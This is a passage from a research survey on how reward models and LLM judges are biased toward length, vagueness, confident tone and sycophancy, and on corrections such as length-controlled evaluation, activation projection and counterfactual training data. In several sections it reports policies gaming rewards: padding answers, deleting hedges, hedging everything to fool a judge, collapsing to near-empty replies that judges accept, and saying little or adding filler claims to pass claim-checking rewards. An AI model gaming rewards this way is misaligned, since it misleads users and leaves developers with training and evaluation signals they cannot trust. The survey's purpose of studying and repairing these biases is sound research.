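Rewarding length alone reproduced nearly all of the measured gain, but the judges didn't always prefer longer text. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than training on length did (an average of 141 tokens against 118), yet those answers did worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive padding is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty may have pushed the policy to add description instead. When they removed the penalty, answers got longer but the win rate fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful, which complicates any attempt to remove it.

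The simplest remedies had mixed results. A stronger KL penalty usually shortened the answers, but they remained longer than the starting model's. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often worked well on Stack, where the answers shrank to 148 tokens and the judges preferred them to the standard policy's 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model picked the preferred answer only 52.6 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the reward model's correlation with length, from 0.67 to 0.62.

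### Length-controlled evaluation

Judges with the same bias can hide the problem by scoring longer answers as better. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark at the time, used GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model against its own ordinary answers, where its win rate is 50 per cent by default. The rate fell to 22.9 per cent when they prompted the model to be concise and rose to 64.3 per cent when they asked for as much detail as possible.

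Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of equal length. It fits this logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model m beats baseline b) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Here logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The θ terms describe the overall quality of the two models. The answers differ in length by d, which has standard deviation s, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The last term accounts for the difficulty γₓ of instruction x, which may affect one model more than the other. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

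Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and one model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the wordier model wins 68 per cent of comparisons before the correction and 50 per cent after it. If its answers were two standard deviations longer, its uncorrected win rate would rise to only 72 per cent, because tanh makes each further increase in length count for less.

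The correction narrowed the range of the baseline model's scores from 22.9–64.3 per cent to 41.9–51.6 per cent. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction had less effect on weaker models. The gap between Claude 2.1's concise and detailed versions shrank only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5 points to 6, although both gaps became smaller relative to the models' scores. The remaining gaps are not necessarily bias, since a very concise answer can leave out something the user wanted.

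A developer could exploit the correction by shortening a model's weak answers. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's corrected score. Dubois and colleagues discourage this by regularising φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model's quality first.

LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, applied a similar regression to people's votes. The regression divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a difference of 20 tokens becomes 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

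### Three ways to take length out of a reward

These regressions correct a comparison between whole models, but training requires a corrected score for each answer. The obvious choice is reward − α × length, where α is a fixed penalty per token or character. However, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the relationship between reward and length can keep changing with the policy, so a value of α that suits the start of training may not suit the end.

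Their alternative is to separate quality from length while training the reward model. The final layer produces two scores for each answer, a quality score Q and a length score V. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

ranking loss = −log logistic[(Q + V for the preferred answer) − (Q + V for the other)]

length loss = |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of V with length

The ranking loss trains the two scores to jointly predict people's choices. The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when Q is uncorrelated with length and V is perfectly correlated with it. V can then account for people's preference for longer answers, and Q for the rest. The developer discards V and trains the policy on Q alone.

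Chen and colleagues compared policies whose answers were of similar length, because their LLM judges also favoured long answers. Across many training settings, policies trained on Q generally had higher win scores than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even when a length penalty was added to the ordinary model's reward. A stronger KL penalty also kept answers shorter, but it kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered its win score.

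Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. They assume that each reward is the sum of the answer's quality and a bias that depends only on its length. To estimate the bias, they fit a smooth curve through the rewards of many answers, giving more weight to answers of similar length. Then

corrected gap = (reward of A − reward of B) − (curve at A's length − curve at B's length)

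Suppose answer A has 600 characters and a reward of 2.0, and answer B has 200 characters and a reward of 1.6. If the curve is at 1.9 for 600 characters and 1.2 for 200, subtracting these values leaves A with 0.1 and B with 0.4, so B now scores higher. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the method raised the average score of 33 models by 3.11 points. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

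The method assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If longer answers are more complete, part of the 0.7 is deserved. If that part is 0.4, only 0.3 is bias and A should win by 0.1, so the correction would have reversed a correct decision. *ODIN* carries the same risk, because it forces the quality score to be uncorrelated with length even if actual quality is correlated with it.

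A newer approach works on the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collect the activations h for verbose and concise versions of correct answers. They subtract the concise average from the verbose average and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p that represents verbosity. Before the reward model computes a score, they remove this direction:

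new h = h − (p·h) p

In most reward models the final step is linear, so that reward = w·h plus a constant. In that case,

new reward = old reward − (p·h)(w·p)

The term p·h measures how verbose the answer appears in the activations, and w·p measures how much the reward rises with apparent verbosity. The correction lowers the reward for verbose answers if w·p is positive and raises it if w·p is negative, so the same procedure can correct reward models biased either for or against verbosity.

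### Reward models that penalise correct long answers

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because a solution can be made longer without becoming wrong. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct and an incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. It then rewrote the correct one to be at least two to three times as long, averaging 477 words. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. If only correctness mattered, the short and long versions would outscore it equally often.

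| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Concise correct, after | Verbose correct, before | Verbose correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the classic bias towards long answers. It could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones at normal lengths, and it scored 83.7 per cent on verbose solutions because it rewarded length, so its fall to 46.6 per cent is what a successful correction should produce.

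The four newer models did worse on verbose solutions than on concise ones, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think these efforts can overcorrect. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points when the correct solution was verbose, and the repair recovered most of that loss.

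Skywork-Llama-8B gained only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, so a high overall score did not guarantee that the repair would work. Leftover information about length doesn't obviously explain the result, because in a related test, removing one direction erased length more thoroughly from this model's activations than from those of Skywork-Qwen-8B, which improved by 10 points.

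The repair lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, but it also did little to help the newer models choose among ordinary solutions. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, the average accuracy of the picks rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. None of the other four changed by more than 0.2 points, probably because their scores already had almost no correlation with length on these solutions.

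In the same experiment, Huang and colleagues' regression reduced the correlation between reward and length across prompts but not within them. When answers to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the average correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to a single prompt, however, the average size of the correlation was 0.12, slightly more than the 0.10 without any correction. A likely reason is that the appropriate length varies by prompt, but the regression fits one curve to all prompts. Best-of-n sampling and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, so a developer should check for length bias within prompts.

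### How much chatbots overrun

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured the length of chatbots' answers directly. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough:

- 60 unclear or minimal inputs, such as "..." or "fix this", which call for a brief acknowledgement or a request to clarify
- 126 factual questions, such as "Who wrote 1984?"
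- 118 requests for one line of code or a single command

For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They shortened it until removing anything more would spoil it, and they revised or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the result. For "Who wrote 1984?" the answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. A response's YapScore is its excess length in characters:

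YapScore = max(0, response length − length of the shortest adequate answer)

The YapIndex is the average of the median scores in the three categories. The researchers tested 76 models and model settings without a system prompt, and did not count formatting symbols or separately reported reasoning. The table shows a selection.

| Model | YapIndex | Unclear inputs | Facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
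| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
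| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The oldest model in the table had the least excess of all 76, and GLM-4.5 had the most. Models also wrote too much in response to different kinds of prompts. GPT-4o was brief on unclear inputs but added explanation around one-line commands, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Given only the input "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, rainbows, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and Spider-Man.

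Borisov and colleagues report that newer models tend to be wordier, but the correlation between wordiness and release date was only 0.21 across 57 models. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large more than one time in ten. The GLM family became much less wordy, falling from 1,427 for version 4.5 to 66.3 for version 4.7. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

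The benchmark doesn't measure why models write what they do, so it can't show how much of the excess comes from reward models. It also doesn't check correctness, so a short wrong answer gets a perfect score. Extra text can introduce errors. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, then added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though it gave figures showing Mercury to be twice as wide.

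Length is still growing on other measures. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Much of the reasoning models' growth is presumably working that users need not read. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, also tested small models that answer questions about images. Its own 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 30 tokens per answer and 69.1 per cent accuracy, while Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284 tokens and 70.4 per cent. General wordiness did not improve accuracy in any of eight groups of skills. Step-by-step reasoning did better than short answers in four groups for models with 2 billion parameters, but in only one for models with 4 billion.

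### Length and emptiness

Long answers may score well because they contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer's appeal to a judge into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information, which does depend on length. In the paper's experiments, length affected the judge's preferences by changing the information mass. A developer who removes everything related to length from the score may therefore discard a useful signal about content. But information mass doesn't measure substance either, because an answer can contain plenty of information that doesn't help the reader, such as three accurate paragraphs on how lithium cells age for a shopper who asked about battery life.

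Correcting for length doesn't change comparisons between equally long answers, because the length terms in Huang and colleagues' formula and in length-controlled AlpacaEval cancel to zero. A reward model that can't tell a specific 50-word answer from a vacuous one of the same length still can't after the correction.

When answers differ in length, a correction for length can favour the empty one. Suppose the shortest adequate reply to the question about the laptop's battery is "Six hours". YapScore counts the characters an answer has beyond that reply, so "Battery life depends on many factors" scores 27 and "About six hours, or four if you play games" scores 33. The first answer therefore ranks above the second, even though it doesn't tell the shopper how long the battery lasts.

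Text beyond the shortest adequate answer can be worth reading. When asked to name the world's largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that a desert is a place with little rain or snow, not necessarily a hot one. YapBench counts the explanation as excess, but a reader who expected the Sahara would probably want it.

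## How reward models treat vague, hedged and empty answers

Correcting a reward model for length does not ensure that it gives the more informative answer a higher score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often score the vaguer of two similarly long answers higher. Other groups have found that reward models and LLM judges give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Training a policy on such scores therefore encourages broad statements in a confident tone.

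### Isolating one fault

Vague and specific answers usually differ in other ways too, so a preference between them doesn't show which difference mattered. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite one of its own answers to be vaguer, then rewrite the vague version to be specific again. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original. Any polish or odd phrasing from rewriting should appear in both versions, so the main remaining difference is the vagueness.

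The first instruction was to write an overview that touches on many aspects without detail. The second was to cover the most relevant aspect in more depth, at roughly the same length. In their example about the benefits of exercise, the vague version mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being, while the specific one explains that exercise "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk".

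The researchers did the same for needless length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon and sycophancy, using 100 questions for each fault. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a vague answer is plainly a poor one, and the sycophancy questions contained an opinion that the answer could flatter. The published instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a printing error, since the models' strong preference for the structured versions suggests that the pairs did differ.

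Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote became the human label. The study then uses two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the faulty version

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

An ideal model would have zero miscalibration and the same skew as people. A model with the same skew can still choose the faulty version in the wrong cases. If people prefer the vague version in 20 pairs out of 100 and the model prefers it in 20 different pairs, both have a skew of 20 per cent, but they disagree on 40 pairs.

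### What the reward models preferred

The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers trained them all on the same Skywork preference data. The table gives averages over the four. In the last column, a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, and pairs without a majority are left out.

| Fault | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration | Agreement between people |
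|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% | 85.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 77.3% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 71.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people's | about 50% | 40.6% | 74.1% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% | 80.7% |

(The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration over the five faults, which was 39.4 per cent.)

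Three people flipping coins would score 75 per cent on this measure of agreement, because they would be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The human labels for length and sycophancy are therefore close to noise, and no model could have matched them well. The labels for vagueness are much better, but the three raters were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expertise. They knew what the study was testing and could probably tell which answer was the vague one.

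The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version slightly less than half the time, so they showed no overall preference for jargon. They were also bad at predicting when people would prefer it. They disagreed with people at least as often as a model that chose jargon at random 47.5 per cent of the time, which would disagree on about 49 per cent of pairs. People preferred lists as much as the models did, so this test found little wrong with the models' preference for structure.

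Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The models chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for people. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Where the preference may come from

The researchers next measured how strongly each fault predicted which answer won. The average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so people tended to reject what the model rewarded. This difference in sign matters more than the difference in strength that the researchers describe, with the faults nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices. The average includes structure, which people liked, so the average for the other four faults must be more negative than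 −0.12.

The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time; the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent. A reward model can turn such mild preferences into strong ones, as Singhal and colleagues found for length in other preference data.

This account fits vagueness less well. Vagueness correlated with people's choices about as much in the training data as in the new pairs, yet in the new pairs people chose the vague answer much less often than the models did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

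### Teaching a reward model to reject the faulty version

To reduce the biases, the researchers used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training examples altered in one chosen respect. For vagueness, they took existing preference pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o rewrite only the rejected answer to be vague. They then fine-tuned the reward models to score the preferred answer above the vague one, using 1,000 pairs for vagueness and 500 to 1,000 for each of the other faults.

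Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that people choose the preferred answer. If vagueness adds 0.8 to the rejected answer's score, the prediction falls to 55 per cent. Training on the new pair widens the gap again, which the model can do by giving less credit for vagueness.

The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

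| Fault | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

According to the main text, miscalibration on vagueness fell by 22.8 points. Average miscalibration over the five faults fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. Training on vagueness, jargon and length together also worked, though it reduced miscalibration on vagueness by only 17.9 points.

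Most of the 17-point improvement for jargon could have come from the models choosing jargon less often, rather than from learning when people want technical terms. Their skew fell to about 22 per cent. A model choosing jargon at random at that rate would disagree with people on about 34 per cent of pairs, 15 points fewer than before.

Miscalibration rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy and from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection, because the models' skew was already below people's for sycophancy and equal to it for structure. This explanation works for structure, because people chose the list about nine times in ten, so a model that training switches from the list to the prose usually ends up disagreeing with them. If the switched pairs were typical, a 10-point fall in skew would raise miscalibration by about 8 points.

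The explanation works poorly for sycophancy. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, so a reward model that switches away from it should remove about as many disagreements with them as it creates. Noise is a better explanation, because the raters agreed little and the interval is wide. Even a real rise in disagreement might not be a problem, since a developer may not want a reward model to favor flattering answers as often as the public does.

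GPT-4o wrote the faulty versions for both training and testing, so the repaired reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague. The researchers also did not compare their method with training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for a similar repair, aimed at faults such as padding and needless breadth. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial features, one reward model rose from 70.2 to 77.8 per cent with the targeted pairs and to 74.8 per cent with ordinary ones. Another rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent with the targeted pairs and to 76.2 per cent with ordinary ones. The targeted pairs worked better, but ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of each gain.

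### Judges that mark down doubt

Unlike vagueness, hedging affects how firmly an answer makes a claim rather than what it claims. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to test whether judges penalise hedging. In its main task, a judge uses a question and a reference answer to decide whether a model's answer is correct. GPT-4o added phrases of confidence or doubt to 2,000 answers, and annotators checked that the results sounded natural. The phrases don't change whether an answer is correct, so they shouldn't change the verdict.

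The table shows how often each judge accepted 844 correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

| Judge | Plain | With confidence | With doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by 47.2 points when answers expressed doubt, and GPT-4o's fell by 19.0. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, and accepted slightly more doubtful answers than plain ones. On a sample of 100 questions, human judges were about as accurate on doubtful answers (87.0 per cent) as on plain ones (87.3 per cent). The judges could see the reference answer, so they did not need to treat the writer's doubt as evidence of a mistake.

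Expressions of doubt could reverse a judge model's ranking of two other models. Llama-3-70B, acting as the judge, chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6 per cent of the time, but only 22.8 per cent of the time after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers.

These judges are now history, but newer reward models share the bias. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to factual and reasoning questions. They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible answers in this order:

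correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five of their reward models reversed the last step, preferring a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Removing a single direction from the activations, as in their correction for length bias, reduced the bias against hedging in every model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1 per cent afterwards.

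When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the model scored the user's answer higher 24 to 63 per cent of the time. The same repair, removing one direction, couldn't reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) also found that reward models favour answers with a high stated confidence, whatever their quality. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave negative rewards to statements with weakening phrases. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored hedged answers to job-interview questions 0.41 to 1.30 points below confident ones.

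### Why vagueness can win while doubt loses

The two results are compatible because an answer can be vague without containing any word of doubt. The question about the laptop's battery shows the combinations:

| | Firm | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "It lasts six hours." | "I think it lasts about six hours." |
| Vague | "It supports a wide range of everyday uses." | "It may depend on several factors." |

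A vague answer stated firmly can sound thorough, and a judge that looks for errors will find none in it. "I think" is a visible sign that an answer could be wrong. A judge that relies on these two cues can rank the firm, vague answer above a specific answer that expresses doubt, although only the specific answer helps the person asking.

GPT-4o was a judge in both *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and EMBER, so one model can probably have both tendencies. He et al. found a similar combination in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, which favoured answers that brought in related topics and answers with more assertive wording. It also favoured precise-looking statements of uncertainty, such as an added "80–90% confidence", so how it scores uncertainty may depend on whether the wording sounds expert or hesitant. They drew these patterns from only 50 pairs of answers.

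Not all judge models prefer vague answers, however. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes a test for "concreteness" bias, a preference for answers with specific details, numbers and complex terms. *BiasScope* (2026) found that a small judge model preferred specific information even where general information would have been more useful. Broad coverage and exact figures can both make an answer look well informed, and which scores higher may depend on the question and the model. The vagueness result comes from 100 questions about one research field, so a developer should repeat the test on the kinds of question the policy will answer.

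### When hedging raises the score

Hedging can also raise an answer's score. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, took 96 answers about images and changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be". They also added stock openings about the visual evidence. Average scores from Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which started between 2.1 and 2.4, rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points. Each judge also flagged one to three fewer answers as containing invented details.

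In a set of preference pairs that LLM judges labelled, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, a small model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before.

Some of the rise in scores may be deserved. The judges had flagged more than half of the original answers, and under Fein and colleagues' ordering, a hedged wrong claim should score higher than an unhedged one. The edit also combined hedges with stock openings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A count of hedges also doesn't show whether the trained model hedged the claims it was likely to get wrong.

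The grader's task may explain why these results differ from EMBER's. A judge deciding whether an answer is correct can treat doubt as a failure to answer, while a judge looking for invented details can excuse them if the answer expresses doubt. Training data also affects how reward models treat hedging. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred answers in one set of training pairs happened to be longer and more hedged. After training on that set, the correlation between the reward model's preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

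### Why a hedge penalty can punish calibration

A model is calibrated, in the usual sense, if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. (Bharadwaj and colleagues instead use "miscalibration" to mean disagreement with people.) A flat penalty on hedges works against calibration. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and any hedge subtracts 0.3. If the model is right with probability p, a direct answer scores p on average and a hedged one scores p − 0.3. The direct answer always scores higher on average, even when the model is almost certainly wrong.

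For hedging to pay only when the model is unsure, the effect of a hedge must depend on whether the answer is correct. These invented rewards follow the order that Fein and colleagues recommend:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 |
| Hedged | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A direct answer still scores p on average, but a hedged one now scores 0.3 + 0.4p. The hedged answer scores higher when p is below 0.5, so the model does best by hedging only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. A reward model that scores direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones removes this incentive to hedge.

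Real hedges are a weak sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2 per cent. This could explain how a reward model learns to penalise hedges, since doing so slightly favours correct answers in ordinary text. But once the score becomes a reward, a policy can raise it by deleting the hedges without correcting the errors, which leaves readers without that warning.

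Making a reward model ignore statements of confidence completely can worsen its calibration. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred a "high" confidence label on questions they could answer and a lower one on questions they couldn't. The correlation between the preferred label and the ability to answer ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the five models. Removing the directions for confidence raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, which had been the best calibrated. Removing them at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35.

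A milder penalty allows some hedges for free. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses one in training a model to caption images, to stop it from gaming the judge by hedging everything:

new reward = reward × exp(−0.1 × number of hedges above a free quota)

The quota of hedges grows with the length of the caption. One hedge above the quota leaves about 90 per cent of the reward, and five leave about 61 per cent. Occasional doubt therefore loses little or no reward, but the rule only counts phrases such as "possibly" and "appears", so five justified hedges above the quota reduce the reward as much as five evasive ones.

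Few of these studies train a policy on the repaired reward model, but *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does. It edits the reward model's final layer, which can reduce the model's dependence on features such as length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, and it selects the edits that matter most for each dataset. Policies trained on the edited reward wrote less padding than those trained on the original. For a small Qwen model, the average answer was 285 words instead of 331, and quality ratings rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For a small Llama model, quality stayed about the same. The ratings covered quality, needless length and sycophancy, but not whether the answers became more specific or the hedges better placed.

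### Credit for nearly empty answers

Some judges have accepted replies with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no reasoning, yet the judge kept marking them correct. As in EMBER, the judge had a reference answer to compare them with.

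The researchers then tested a range of judges with such replies. On one of five test sets, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 66 per cent of them on average, GPT-4o 10 per cent and Claude 4 fewer than 1 per cent. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor majority voting reliably helped.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 nearly empty answers labelled as wrong. Both judges then accepted almost none of the empty replies in any of the five test sets, including kinds of reply that were absent from training. The smaller judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.90.

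These replies are much easier to recognise than a fluent paragraph of generalities, and the study did not test whether the retrained judges would reject such a paragraph. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also made the judges much less likely to accept empty replies, but this remedy would be hard to apply to vague text. A judge with a reference answer can often work without the question, but judging whether a reply is vague usually requires it.

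## Rewards that count supported claims

A judge that scores a whole answer at once can reward it for sounding thorough. Some developers instead split the answer into separate claims, check each claim against evidence and base the reward on the counts. This makes it harder to score well with wrong answers, but a policy can still easily raise its score by saying very little, so that it makes few mistakes, or by adding filler claims, which are true and supported but don't help answer the question. Experiments have found both behaviors. However, the largest comparison of such methods gives weaker evidence that policies learn to add filler claims than its abstract suggests.

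### From an answer to a score

The best-documented reward of this kind comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. It relies on VeriScore, an existing tool that checks an answer in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims that someone could verify.
2. A search engine looks for web pages that bear on each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the search results support the claim.

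A formula then turns the number of claims, T, and the number of supported claims, S, into a reward. Suppose an answer reads "The battery lasts six hours, charges in 90 minutes and is perfect for busy people." The first two parts are checkable claims. The third is puffery, which VeriScore should skip, so it adds nothing to the reward. But "Battery life depends on many factors" is also checkable, and plenty of web pages support it, so it gets as much credit as the six-hour figure, which is what a shopper would want to know.

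The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training. Chen and colleagues ran many of the operations in parallel and cut this to under five seconds, using 32 high-end GPUs for the checking alone.

VeriScore counts a true claim as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* by having two of the team label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted, but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. These wrong rejections probably favour generic claims over specific ones, because evidence for widely known facts is easier to find.

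### Why precision alone favours saying little

The simplest reward is precision, S/T, the share of claims that are supported. Suppose a model can state four facts about a laptop, and its chances of getting them right are 95, 90, 80 and 60 per cent. It starts with the facts it is most likely to get right.

| Facts stated | Average precision | Chance that all are right | Average S/(1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|
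| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Precision is highest when the model states one fact and stops. An all-or-nothing reward, shown in the third column, creates an even stronger incentive to say little. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) tests one such reward, which gives 1 to an answer with no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 to every other answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a similar reward as a baseline.

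In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained to avoid errors learned to do so by giving brief or uninformative answers. The researchers tried two remedies. The first added a reward when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's. This barely raised the number of claims, perhaps because the original model's long answers contained so many fabrications that the judge kept choosing the shorter ones. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on three benchmarks.

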